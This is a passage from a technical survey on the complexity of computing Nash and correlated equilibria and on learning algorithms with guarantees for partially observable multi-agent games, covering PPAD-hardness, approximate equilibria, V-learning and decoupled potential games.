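The one-agent result applies to Nash equilibria because, when only one agent's actions matter, an equilibrium is an optimal policy for that agent. An algorithm that could find equilibria and compute their returns could therefore answer the PSPACE-complete question. Even checking a proposed equilibrium of a POMG requires finding each agent's best response, which means solving a POMDP for each one.

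The NEXP result does not carry over to equilibria in the same way, because it concerns the best joint policy. An equilibrium can be much worse than that, as in the example of the rescuers who follow their own signals. In any game with a shared reward, agents who take turns switching to a deterministic best response raise the common return with each switch. They must therefore eventually reach an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one and getting there may take a very long time.

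### A search that always succeeds

The strategic obstacle is easiest to see in a one-shot game with a complete payoff table, which is a POMG with a horizon of 1. If the game has two players and is zero-sum, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. For other games, researchers searched for half a century without finding a fast general algorithm.

The usual evidence that a problem is hard is a proof that it is NP-complete, like the problem of finding values that make a Boolean formula true. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), explain why finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-complete, with an argument they credit to Nimrod Megiddo. If every formula could be turned into a game whose equilibria reveal whether the formula has a solution, then an equilibrium for a formula without a solution would be a short, easily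 checked proof that none exists. Most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist. The argument doesn't apply to finding an equilibrium with a special property, such as the highest total payoff, and that problem is NP-complete.

Papadimitriou therefore defined PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem is end-of-the-line, which Farina describes in the lecture notes *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*. The nodes of a graph are all the strings of n bits. One circuit, N, maps each node to a proposed next node, and another, P, maps each node to a proposed previous node. An edge runs from v to w only if N(v) = w and P(w) = v. Every node therefore has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of lines, loops and isolated nodes. Given that the all-zeros node is one end of a line, the task is to find another end.

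The other end must exist because a finite line has two ends. But with n = 100, the line could pass through about 10^30 nodes, and a computer that followed a billion edges a second would take 40 trillion years to reach the end. An algorithm could look for shortcuts in the two circuits, but nobody has found an algorithm that does this for every pair. PPAD consists of the search problems that translate efficiently into this one.

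### From games to lines and back

Nash's existence proof is the basis for turning the search for an equilibrium into a search for the end of a path through a graph. The proof defines a function that takes a strategy profile and shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would earn that player more. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the function leaves at least one profile unchanged, and any such profile is an equilibrium.

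A fixed point can be found approximately in two dimensions by dividing the space of profiles into tiny triangles and giving each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which the function moves it. A triangle with all three colours must be close to a fixed point, because a continuous function can move neighbouring points in conflicting directions only if it barely moves them. Each side with one red and one yellow corner serves as a door. A triangle has at most two doors, so a walk through them never branches. The colours on the boundary prevent the walk from leaving the square, and it can stop only in a three-coloured triangle. The walk always reaches one, but each additional digit of accuracy multiplies the number of triangles. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games since the 1960s, follows a similar path.

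Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou also found a translation in the other direction, which proves the problem is PPAD-complete. They embedded an arbitrary graph of lines in a three-dimensional cube and defined a continuous function on the cube whose approximate fixed points lie only at unknown ends of lines. A circuit of simple arithmetic operations computes this function, and they built a game that simulates the circuit. Each player chooses "stop" or "go", and the player's probability of choosing "go" represents a number.

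For example, to make player z's number Z equal the product of X and Y, the numbers of players x and y, the construction adds a mediator, w, who earns XY for stopping and Z for going. It also rewards z for doing the opposite of w. If Z were greater than XY, w would go, so z would stop and Z would be 0. If Z were less than XY, w would stop, so z would go and Z would be 1. Both cases contradict their assumptions, so every equilibrium has Z = XY. Other small games add and compare numbers, and a final group makes the circuit's input equal its output, so that an equilibrium of the whole game encodes a fixed point.

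The proof reduces this game's many players to three "lawyers", each of whom plays for a group of clients who do not interact with one another. The lawyers also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, which forces them to give all their clients equal weight. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng noticed that the construction only needs to multiply by constants, so two players are enough.

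Hidden information does not make the problem any harder than PPAD if the input is the complete game tree. Kousha Etessami proved in 2021 that, for trees with perfect recall and any number of players, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, as is finding an approximate version of a subgame-perfect one. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem. For a POMG, however, the tree can be exponentially larger than the description of the game, which compounds the difficulty of finding an equilibrium.

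NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For PSPACE-complete and PPAD-complete problems, this is a conjecture. The conjecture about PPAD is the stronger assumption, because every PPAD problem would be solvable in polynomial time if P = NP, and might be even if P ≠ NP.

### Irrational probabilities and approximate equilibria

With three or more players, a computer may be unable to write down an exact equilibrium as a list of fractions. In the following game, players 1 and 2 each choose to go or stay, and player 3 chooses to object or keep quiet. Staying earns 0. Going earns 1, plus 2 if the other player also goes, minus 4 if player 3 objects. Player 3 earns 1/2 for keeping quiet. If it objects, it earns 1 when both other players go and 0 otherwise.

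Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go. If xy were more than 1/2, player 3 would always object, and then neither of them would want to go. If xy were less than 1/2, player 3 would never object, and both would go. So xy must be exactly 1/2, and the remaining conditions give a single equilibrium, in which x = y = 1/√2 (about 0.707) and player 3 objects about 60% of the time. In two-player games, each player's indifference condition is linear in the other's probabilities, so if the payoffs are rational numbers, there is always an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With a third player, the conditions can include products like xy, so the only equilibrium can be irrational, as it is here.

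Researchers therefore study ε-Nash equilibria, usually with payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that these need not be near an exact equilibrium. Their hardness proof covers values of ε that shrink exponentially as the game grows, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to values that shrink only polynomially.

For a fixed ε, two-player games are somewhat easier. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with n actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of about (log n)/ε² actions. Trying all such lists takes roughly n^((log n)/ε²) steps, more than polynomial but much less than exponential. In 2016, Aviad Rubinstein showed that for some fixed ε no algorithm can do much better, assuming PPAD-ETH. PPAD-ETH is the hypothesis that end-of-the-line takes time exponential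 in the size of its two circuits, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger values of ε. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.31 as the smallest ε achieved so far for two players. This guarantee is weak. In Kuhn poker, where winnings range from −2 to 2 chips, it would correspond to an ε of 1.24 chips, while the naive cautious pair already achieves 1/3 of a chip.

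For three players, the best known polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε just above 1/2, and the known way of extending it to more players gives an ε of about 8/9 for ten. Deng, Li and colleagues show that if PPAD-ETH holds, the guarantee must weaken as players are added, because for every fixed ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of every game.

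Even approximate equilibria can be hard to compute in games with many players where each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2022) introduced a circuit problem that helped establish the exact threshold for hardness when each player has two actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A fair coin toss earns the average of the two actions, so if every player tosses one, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by switching. For every fixed ε below 1/2, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed improvement on the coin tosses in every such game.

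### Correlation over time

Correlated equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) are the obvious alternatives to Nash equilibria. In a one-shot game with a payoff table, their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find either kind quickly. In a game with many steps, whether they can be found quickly depends on what kind of policy is acceptable.

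Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard in fully observed games with discounted rewards and no final step. A stationary policy gives the same recommendations every time play returns to a state. The result holds even with two players, only one of whom acts in each state, and with the approximation error ε and the discount factor fixed. Such games have no simultaneous choices to correlate, so a CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

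*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether this collapse is the only reason for the hardness. It proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete when both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects which state comes next. In the paper's construction, the other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action and 0 otherwise, while the controller chooses actions mainly for the value of the states they lead to. Together these incentives force the policy to encode a solution to a circuit problem, even though the players' actions may remain strongly correlated and the CCE need not be close to any Nash equilibrium.

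Both results depend on stationarity. If recommendations can also depend on the step number, backward induction works. It cuts the game off at a distant step, where discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible, solves that step as a one-shot game, and then works back one step at a time. A stationary policy has no last step to start from, and the value of acting in a state can depend on what the same policy does when play returns there. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues note that in single-controller games, ordinary learning algorithms can also find a CCE efficiently if the players may draw one shared random seed at the start and then follow the stationary policies it selects.

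These hardness results apply to a neural network whose only input is the current state, since such a network is a stationary policy. A stationary equilibrium exists in these games, but no efficient algorithm finds one in every case unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. The results do not imply that CCEs are hard to find in a finite-horizon game whose policies can keep track of time.

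### Correlated equilibrium with long plans

A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over complete policies. A game tree can have exponentially many complete policies, so the linear program for finding a correlated equilibrium can be exponentially large. Whether this could be avoided was a prominent open question from at least 2008.

*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, October 2026) gave a negative answer for a broader class, called polytope games. A strategy in such a game is a point in a region with flat sides, and the payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. Game trees are a special case, because a list of probabilities for sequences of actions describes everything that matters about a player's strategy.

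The proof starts with a simpler game with quadratic payoffs. Player 1 picks a point x, aiming to be close to player 2's point y, while player 2 aims to be close to f(x), where f is a given continuous function. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x is the average of the points that player 2 might be playing, and each of those is an average of values of f. The recommended points therefore form what Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues call a fixed set, in which every point is an average of values that f takes on the set. They prove that finding a small fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point.

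The theorem covers only correlated equilibria that mix a polynomial number of strategy profiles. It also requires the error to be exponentially small, or polynomially small if we assume the PCP-for-PPAD statement, explained below. For a fixed ε, polynomial-time algorithms exist, although their running time grows exponentially in 1/ε.

It also does not settle the question for game trees, which *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) still listed as open in November. Cheval and colleagues have since shown that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of a game tree is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-complete if the equilibrium may mix only a limited number of profiles, roughly the square of the tree's size. Nobody has shown that it is still hard without that limit.

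Computing some less demanding forms of correlation takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree. These include the CCE and the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator reveals each recommendation only when a player reaches the decision it applies to.

Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues cite another 2026 paper by the same team, which gives an efficient algorithm for computing full correlated equilibria in finite-horizon Markov games with a fixed number of players. The result does not extend to POMGs, because it assumes that players see the state, and fixing the number of players excludes large populations.

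### Can almost everybody be almost happy?

In a game with thousands of agents, it may not matter if a few of them could do much better by changing strategy. In *Can Almost Everybody Be Almost Happy?* (2016), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein ask whether ignoring a small share of agents makes an equilibrium easier to compute. They define an (ε, η)-weak equilibrium as a strategy profile in which at most a share η of the agents can gain more than ε by deviating.

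They linked this question to generalised circuits, which are networks of arithmetic gates that can contain loops. A solution assigns a number to every node so that each gate's output is correct to within ε. Finding a solution is PPAD-hard for some fixed ε. The PCP-for-PPAD statement is that, for some fixed ε and δ, the problem remains PPAD-hard even if a fraction δ of the gates may be completely wrong. The name refers to the PCP theorem, which implies that for certain NP-complete problems, satisfying almost all the constraints is as hard as satisfying all of them.

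The statement is not obvious, because a few broken gates can ruin a hardness proof. In the construction based on a three-dimensional cube, only three numbers go from the circuit's output back to its input. Anyone allowed to ignore the gates that enforce those three links could calculate everything else step by step. To prevent this, a circuit needs so many loops that breaking a small share of its gates always leaves some loops intact. The problem becomes easy once the share of gates that may be broken passes a certain threshold, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit values for particular versions of the problem.

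The statement was a conjecture until OpenAI proved it in September 2026. With this proof, the 2016 argument implies that finding a weak equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some fixed positive ε and η, even if every agent has two actions and interacts with only three others. OpenAI's translation makes the problem only slightly larger, so the time required is nearly exponential in the number of agents, assuming PPAD-ETH.

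Measuring distance from equilibrium with NashConv does not make the general problem tractable. If the average gain per agent from deviating is at most εη, then at most a share η of the agents can gain more than ε. An efficient algorithm that always kept NashConv below εη times the number of agents would therefore find weak equilibria, so that goal is PPAD-hard too, even though it allows the total error to grow in proportion to the population.

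Other results that depended on the conjecture no longer need it as an assumption. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang assumed it in their work on CCEs that only have to be stable on average over the starting states, as did Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues showed that if the conjecture holds, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in markets where buyers with fixed budgets accept slightly less than the best bundle they can afford. They also proved the converse for a broad class of these markets. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for a market-based method of assigning people to places.

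With a fixed number of players, the problem remains hard even when a much larger share of players may be unhappy. Deng, Li and colleagues prove this, assuming PPAD-ETH, for every ε and η below 1. When both are 0.9, only one player in ten must be unable to gain more than 0.9. This is almost no requirement, yet for some fixed number of players no polynomial-time algorithm meets it in every game. That number must be above 100, because a known algorithm handles up to 100 players in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The algorithm is of little practical use, since with 100 players and two actions each the table has 2^100 rows.

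### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many lower bounds in computer science rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a Boolean formula made of three-part clauses, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that runs in about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

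The hardness results for PPAD, PSPACE and NEXP do not depend on ETH. Each is a reduction from one problem to another, which holds however fast 3-SAT can be solved. Lower bounds on the number of payoffs an algorithm must query also need no assumption about running times. For example, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues show that finding a sufficiently accurate correlated equilibrium that uses few profiles can take exponentially many queries.

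The new algorithm is also consistent with PPAD-ETH, the assumption that the bounds by Rubinstein and by Deng, Li and colleagues depend on. It reduces the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor, and PPAD-ETH allows for reductions of that size.

In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used ETH to argue that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff in a two-player game takes about n^(log n) steps. Because ETH is false, their argument does not establish this bound, although the bound may still be true. A weaker hypothesis that allows for logarithmic factors would give a bound of similar form.

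The refutation does not provide a practical way to solve games, or even formulas. With a million variables, and assuming base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, the formula above lowers the exponent only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. The actual algorithm is worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from its parameters that it runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

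### What hardness means for a particular game

Each of these theorems is about the worst cases in an infinite family of games. They imply that no training method, including reinforcement learning, can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium of every game unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, but not that any particular game is hard. Kuhn poker, for example, belongs to several of the families above, and its equilibria can be described in a paragraph. The games in the proofs encode arbitrary circuits, and there is little reason to think that a typical card game or market does.

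Chen, Deng and Teng showed that small random changes to the payoffs do not make two-player games easy in general, so hard games are not just isolated cases. But if all the payoffs are random, there is usually an equilibrium in which each player uses very few actions. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta used this in 2005 to give an algorithm that is fast on almost all such games. Real games are neither random nor built from circuits, so neither result shows how hard they are.

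Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argue that if computers cannot find an equilibrium in any reasonable time, it is "ludicrous" to expect people or markets to arrive at it. This is a good objection to using Nash equilibrium as a prediction for every game, but a weaker one for games in which the players demonstrably settle into one. If training reaches a low NashConv in some game, that game was not one of the hard cases, at least at that level of accuracy. A game may still be easy even if training fails, because the cause could be the learning algorithm, the network or the amount of data. Guaranteeing success before training begins requires restrictions on the game, such as limits on what is hidden or on how the agents' interests conflict.

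## For which partially observable games is there a learning algorithm with a guarantee?

A guarantee for a learning algorithm can limit its sample complexity and its computation time. Sample complexity is the number of episodes the agents have to play, since they don't know the game's transition and observation probabilities at the start. Computation time is the time needed to turn the recorded episodes into policies. The hardness results for games with known rules concern computation time, but hidden information can make the sample complexity exponential too.

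Any useful guarantee has to exclude games like a lock with four buttons and a code of 20 presses. The display stays blank until the last press and then shows whether the whole code was right, so the hidden state is whether every press so far was correct. There are 4^20 codes, about 1.1 trillion, and a learner can only try them one by one, however fast its computer.

### When joint observations reveal the state

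Liu and colleagues exclude the lock with a condition on what the agents see between them. Let Z be the matrix whose entry in row o and column s is Z(o | s), the probability of joint observation o in state s. A game is α-weakly revealing, for some α > 0, if at every step

‖Zv‖₂ ≥ α‖v‖₂ for every vector v with one entry per state.

When v is the difference between two beliefs about the state, this means the beliefs predict different observations. α is 0.6 in the rescuers' game. It is 0 in the lock, because the display looks the same whether or not the presses so far were correct.

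No single agent has to identify the state. If one robot senses only the row of a hidden object and another only its column, neither can locate it alone, but their joint observation gives its position, so α is 1. Kuhn poker also has α = 1, since the two cards and the betting make up the whole state. Liu and colleagues show that every game tree with perfect recall has an efficient representation as a POMG with α = 1. If a game has more states than joint observations, they apply the condition to m consecutive steps, and the number of samples needed then grows with the number of joint actions to the power m.

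Card games therefore satisfy the condition easily. A market might not satisfy it if prices depend on something like an accounting fraud that doesn't show up in any trader's data until the fraud collapses.

Their algorithm, optimistic maximum-likelihood estimation, keeps a set of candidate models of the game and repeats four steps:

1. For every agent and every combination of deterministic policies, find the highest return that any candidate model gives that agent.
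2. Treat these returns as the payoff table of a one-shot game and compute an equilibrium of it, which can be a Nash equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium or a CCE.
3. Play an episode with the equilibrium policies and record what every agent observes and does.
4. Keep only the models that explain all the recorded episodes nearly as well as the best model does, as measured by log-likelihood.

After K episodes, it outputs one of the K policy profiles at random.

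The optimism in the first step is what makes the argument work. Write V̄ᵢ for the highest candidate return. With high probability the true model stays in the set, so V̄ᵢ is never below the true return Vᵢ. If π is a Nash equilibrium of the optimistic game, then for every deviation π′ᵢ,

Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ V̄ᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ V̄ᵢ(π).

Agent i's true gain from deviating is therefore at most V̄ᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π), the amount by which the optimistic estimate for π is too high. Playing π produces the data needed to correct that estimate, so large errors cannot persist for long. Once K exceeds a polynomial divided by ε², the output is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1/2.

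The polynomial depends on the horizon, 1/α, and the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations. The model has separate transition probabilities for each state and joint action, so more joint actions mean more probabilities to estimate, which takes more data. The number of joint actions is the product of the numbers of actions available to each agent, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The table assumes each agent has four actions and four observations.

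| Agents | Joint actions | Pairs of a joint action and a joint observation | Individual actions, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 × 10^24 | 80 |

Computation is an even bigger problem. The algorithm's first step goes through every combination of deterministic policies, and even short games have an astronomical number of these. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient in general. Their theorem establishes that a moderate number of episodes contains enough information to find an equilibrium when there are few agents, but it doesn't provide a practical training method.

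### When the learner controls only one agent

The algorithm records every agent's observations. A developer who trains all the agents in a simulator can do that, but a player facing a real opponent usually can't. Liu and colleagues construct two-player zero-sum games with α = 1 in which the joint observations reveal the state, but the learner sees only its own part of them. The learner knows the opponent's fixed policy and everything else about the game except the observation probabilities. Even so, with probability at least 1/2, its total shortfall from the value of the game grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in the size of the game.

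If players can see each other's observations and actions after every episode, a variant of the algorithm keeps the total shortfall over K episodes to the order of √K. Replays make this possible in StarCraft and Dota. It is harder in poker, because players who fold seldom show their cards, and in trading, because traders have good reasons to keep their positions private.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, instead places a revealing condition on the learner's own observations over a short window. The opponent may adapt, but its policy can depend only on the learner's last m policies and has to change smoothly with them. Ordinary regret would be a poor measure here, because it assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way had the learner played differently. Arora uses policy regret. If R(π) is the opponent's settled response to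 a learner that always plays π, and gₜ is its actual policy in episode t, then policy regret after T episodes is

max over π of Σₜ [V(π, R(π)) − V(πₜ, gₜ)].

The algorithm keeps one optimistic policy for a block of episodes and discards the first m − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts. The maximum block length doubles each time, but a block ends early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. Policy regret then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even when the state is visible and the opponent never adapts.

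This guarantee is about commitment and does not lead to a Nash equilibrium in general. The best π in the formula accounts for the opponent's reaction, whereas a best response takes the opponent's policy as fixed. In the entry game, an incumbent facing an adaptive entrant would do best by fighting every entry until the entrant stays away. The assumption that the opponent has a short memory and reacts smoothly may fit a firm that reviews its prices against last month's data, but it doesn't fit a learning algorithm, because a learning algorithm's policy depends on its whole training history.

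### Sharing information

To reduce the computing cost, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, let agents share part of what they know. They divide each agent's history into common information, which everyone has, and private information. Their guarantee covers five arrangements:

- All the agents share everything immediately.
- They share everything one step late.
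- One agent's observations are public immediately and the other's one step late, and all past actions are public.
- Only one agent's actions affect the state. The other sees that agent's observations immediately, while its own arrive after a fixed delay.
- Nobody's actions affect the state, and everyone's observations become public after a fixed delay.

Suppose the rescuers get new signals at every step, share them one step late, and the victim stays put. If both first signals pointed left, then once they are shared, both rescuers believe with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%, that the victim is on the left. Each rescuer's only private information is its newest signal. An imaginary coordinator who sees the common information could give each rescuer a rule, called a prescription, such as "go left unless your new signal says right". Each rescuer has only four possible deterministic prescriptions,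 however long the game has lasted. Garrido-Merchán describes this as an exact reduction of a team's problem to a POMDP with a single fictitious player. When interests differ, the result is a Markov game with the common information as the state and the prescriptions as actions, so backward induction applies.

This requires a common belief that does not depend on the policies the agents have been using. The five arrangements meet this requirement, but poker doesn't. In poker, the bets are common information and the cards are private, and what a bet implies about a card depends on how often the player bluffs. In Kuhn poker, an opening bet comes from the king with probability 3/4 at equilibria where player 1 bluffs, and with probability 1 when the cautious player makes it.

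Common information also accumulates. With perfect recall, the number of combinations of common and private information grows exponentially with the number of steps. Liu and Zhang therefore add a condition called γ-observability, which is close to weak revealing:

‖Zb − Zb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁ for all beliefs b and b′ about the state.

A sensor that reports the true state with probability γ, and a random state otherwise, satisfies it. Under this condition, new observations gradually correct mistaken beliefs about the distant past, so the algorithm can discard all but a recent window of the common information. The time and the number of samples needed are both at most about

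(|A| |O|)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(|S| H |O| / (γε))),

where |A| and |O| count joint actions and joint observations and C is an unspecified constant. Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically. Liu and Zhang also prove that information sharing alone or observability alone is not enough. With only one of them, finding an approximate equilibrium remains PSPACE-hard, even in zero-sum or fully cooperative games.

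A quasi-polynomial bound can still be enormous. For a ten-step version of the rescuers' game, with γ = 0.6, rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^67 if C is 1. The game has only 16^10, or about 10^12, complete joint histories, so listing them all would take less work. The bound describes how the work grows in long games and doesn't estimate the work for a short one.

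The algorithm finds approximate Nash equilibria only in zero-sum and cooperative games. In other games, it finds only CCEs or a version of correlated equilibrium in which agents may deviate from each recommended action as they receive it. Finding a team's best joint policy is harder, because even choosing the best prescriptions for a single step is NP-hard for two agents unless the game has further structure.

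Cars in one company's fleet that share sensor data after a short delay could plausibly satisfy both assumptions. Cars from rival companies probably wouldn't share enough data, and competing traders or bidders would lose money by sharing theirs.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) cites 2022 work by Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi showing that, under standard assumptions from complexity theory, no algorithm can solve observable problems with a single agent in polynomial time. If one of those assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, the lower bound needs a new proof, although it may still be true.

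### The curse of multi-agency

Both positive results for finding equilibria depend on the number of joint actions and joint observations, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Researchers call this growth the curse of multi-agency. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, showed how to avoid it when every agent sees the state. A multi-agent version of Q-learning would estimate a value for each state and joint action. In V-learning, each agent estimates only one value per state and step, V_h(s). It chooses actions with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among a few options when one learns only the result of the option chosen. Each state and step has its own bandit algorithm. When an agent visits state s at step h for the t-th time, it draws an action from the bandit's current probabilities,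 receives reward r, sees the next state s′, and updates

V_h(s) ← (1 − αₜ) V_h(s) + αₜ (r + V_{h+1}(s′) + βₜ), with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t).

The bonus βₜ encourages exploration and shrinks with more visits. The agent then passes r + V_{h+1}(s′) to the bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities. The bandit algorithm must be adversarial, meaning that its regret stays low however the payoffs change. The payoffs can therefore shift as the other agents learn, and no agent needs to see the others' actions.

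The agents reach an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) after H⁵|S|A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, |S| is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions any agent has. Earlier methods needed at least H⁴|S|² × (number of joint actions)/ε² episodes. With 20 agents, four actions each, ten states, ten steps and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 4 × 10⁸ and 10²⁰ episodes, respectively. A different bandit algorithm yields a correlated equilibrium but needs A times as many episodes.

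To play the learned policy, the agents must correlate their actions through a shared random seed, which they use to select an episode from training. In each state, they then select one of the earlier visits to that state and all act as they did at the time. Suppose the rescuers both went left in half of the training episodes and both right in the other half. With a shared seed they always enter the same door, whereas they would split up half the time if each picked an episode independently. In two-player zero-sum games, independent draws do work, and V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues don't attempt to find one in other games, since this is PPAD-hard even in a one-shot game.

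Robots that share a clock could agree on a seed before each episode, but rival firms that did so might be breaking competition law. The guarantee also assumes full observation, because each agent uses the state to look up its values and the group uses it to stay coordinated. If the agents shared all their observations, the joint history could replace the state, but the number of joint histories is exponential in the number of agents, so the curse of multiagency would return. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends V-learning to games with too many states for a table by letting each agent use its own approximation of the values, but it still concerns Markov games, which are fully observed.

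### Independent learning with decoupled dynamics

In May 2026, Jordan and Kamgarpour showed convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium with hidden information, many agents and no communication, but only for a much narrower class of games.

The dynamics must be decoupled. Each agent has its own local state sᵢ, which changes only with its own actions, and its observations depend only on that state:

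P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) and Z(o | s) = ∏ᵢ Zᵢ(oᵢ | sᵢ).

The agents affect one another only through their rewards. The rewards must have a potential, which is a function φ(s, a) such that when one agent changes its own local state and action, its reward changes by exactly as much as φ. If all the agents have the same reward, φ is that reward. Many congestion problems also have a potential. The potential and the decoupled dynamics together make the fully observed version of the game a Markov potential game, in which there is one function of all the agents' policies that changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected return when that agent alone changes its policy.

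The last main condition is filter stability. If two agents with different beliefs take the same action and get the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value. Old information then loses relevance exponentially fast. Jordan and Kamgarpour explain that this requires sufficiently mixing states and sufficiently noisy observations, whereas γ-observability requires informative observations. The mixing requirement fails, for example, when a card stays in a player's hand all game.

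Filter stability justifies replacing the POMG with a finite-window game, in which each agent's policy depends only on its last m observations and the actions between them. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the window game is an equilibrium of the POMG with error at most

ε + 8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1),

even against deviations that use the full history. With ρ = 0.5 and 100 steps, a window of 24 brings the added error below 0.01. An agent with two actions and two observations then has about 140 trillion possible windows, but this number does not depend on how many other agents there are.

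In each round of the algorithm, every agent plays many episodes with a fixed policy and some random exploration. It uses its own data to estimate how its windows follow one another and the average reward of each action. It then computes the best action for each window and shifts its policy slightly towards that action. The steps are small because agents that all switch fully to their best responses at once can cycle. If one rescuer goes left and the other right, each would do better by switching doors alone, but if both switch, they remain apart. With small steps, the potential rises by nearly the sum of the agents' separate improvements, and it can't keep rising because it has a maximum.

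Decoupling removes the exponential dependence on the number of agents, n. The others affect agent i's average rewards but not its transitions, so it never has to model joint actions. The time and number of samples are at most about

(κnHAO/(βε))^(c ρ⁻¹ log(A/(βε))),

where A and O are the largest individual action and observation sets and c is a constant. The exponent does not contain n. The bound does need two further assumptions. Every observation must have probability at least β in every local state, which agents can ensure by adding noise to their own observations. The constant κ must also be moderate, meaning that the policies learned during training visit the windows that a best response would visit often enough. Nobody can verify this before training. The theorem also promises only that at least one of the policy profiles produced along the way is an ε-Nash equilibrium, without identifying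 it.

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in two simulations. In the first, two users of a radio channel each have a queue that is empty or holds one packet, and choose whether to transmit in each of six steps. Both are penalized if they transmit at the same time. Their sensors show the true state of the queue with probability 0.1 and a random reading otherwise. The game is small enough to compute exact best responses with full memory. Over about 20 rounds, the largest gain from deviating fell by one to two orders of magnitude and then levelled off, at a lower value for longer windows. But ρ was only about 0.004, which makes the theoretical error bound for a window of five about 280. Returns in this game cannot exceed 6, so the bound does not explain why the algorithm worked so well.

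In the second simulation, two robots cross a small grid through a narrow passage, with a penalty for sharing a cell. With a window of one, their combined return was about −19. Windows of two and three raised it to 5.15 and 5.32. Filter stability fails in this game because robots that reach the goal stay there. There were too many histories to compute a full-memory best response, so the experiment measured the robots' performance but not how close they were to equilibrium. Both simulations had two agents, so neither tested the claim about large numbers of agents.

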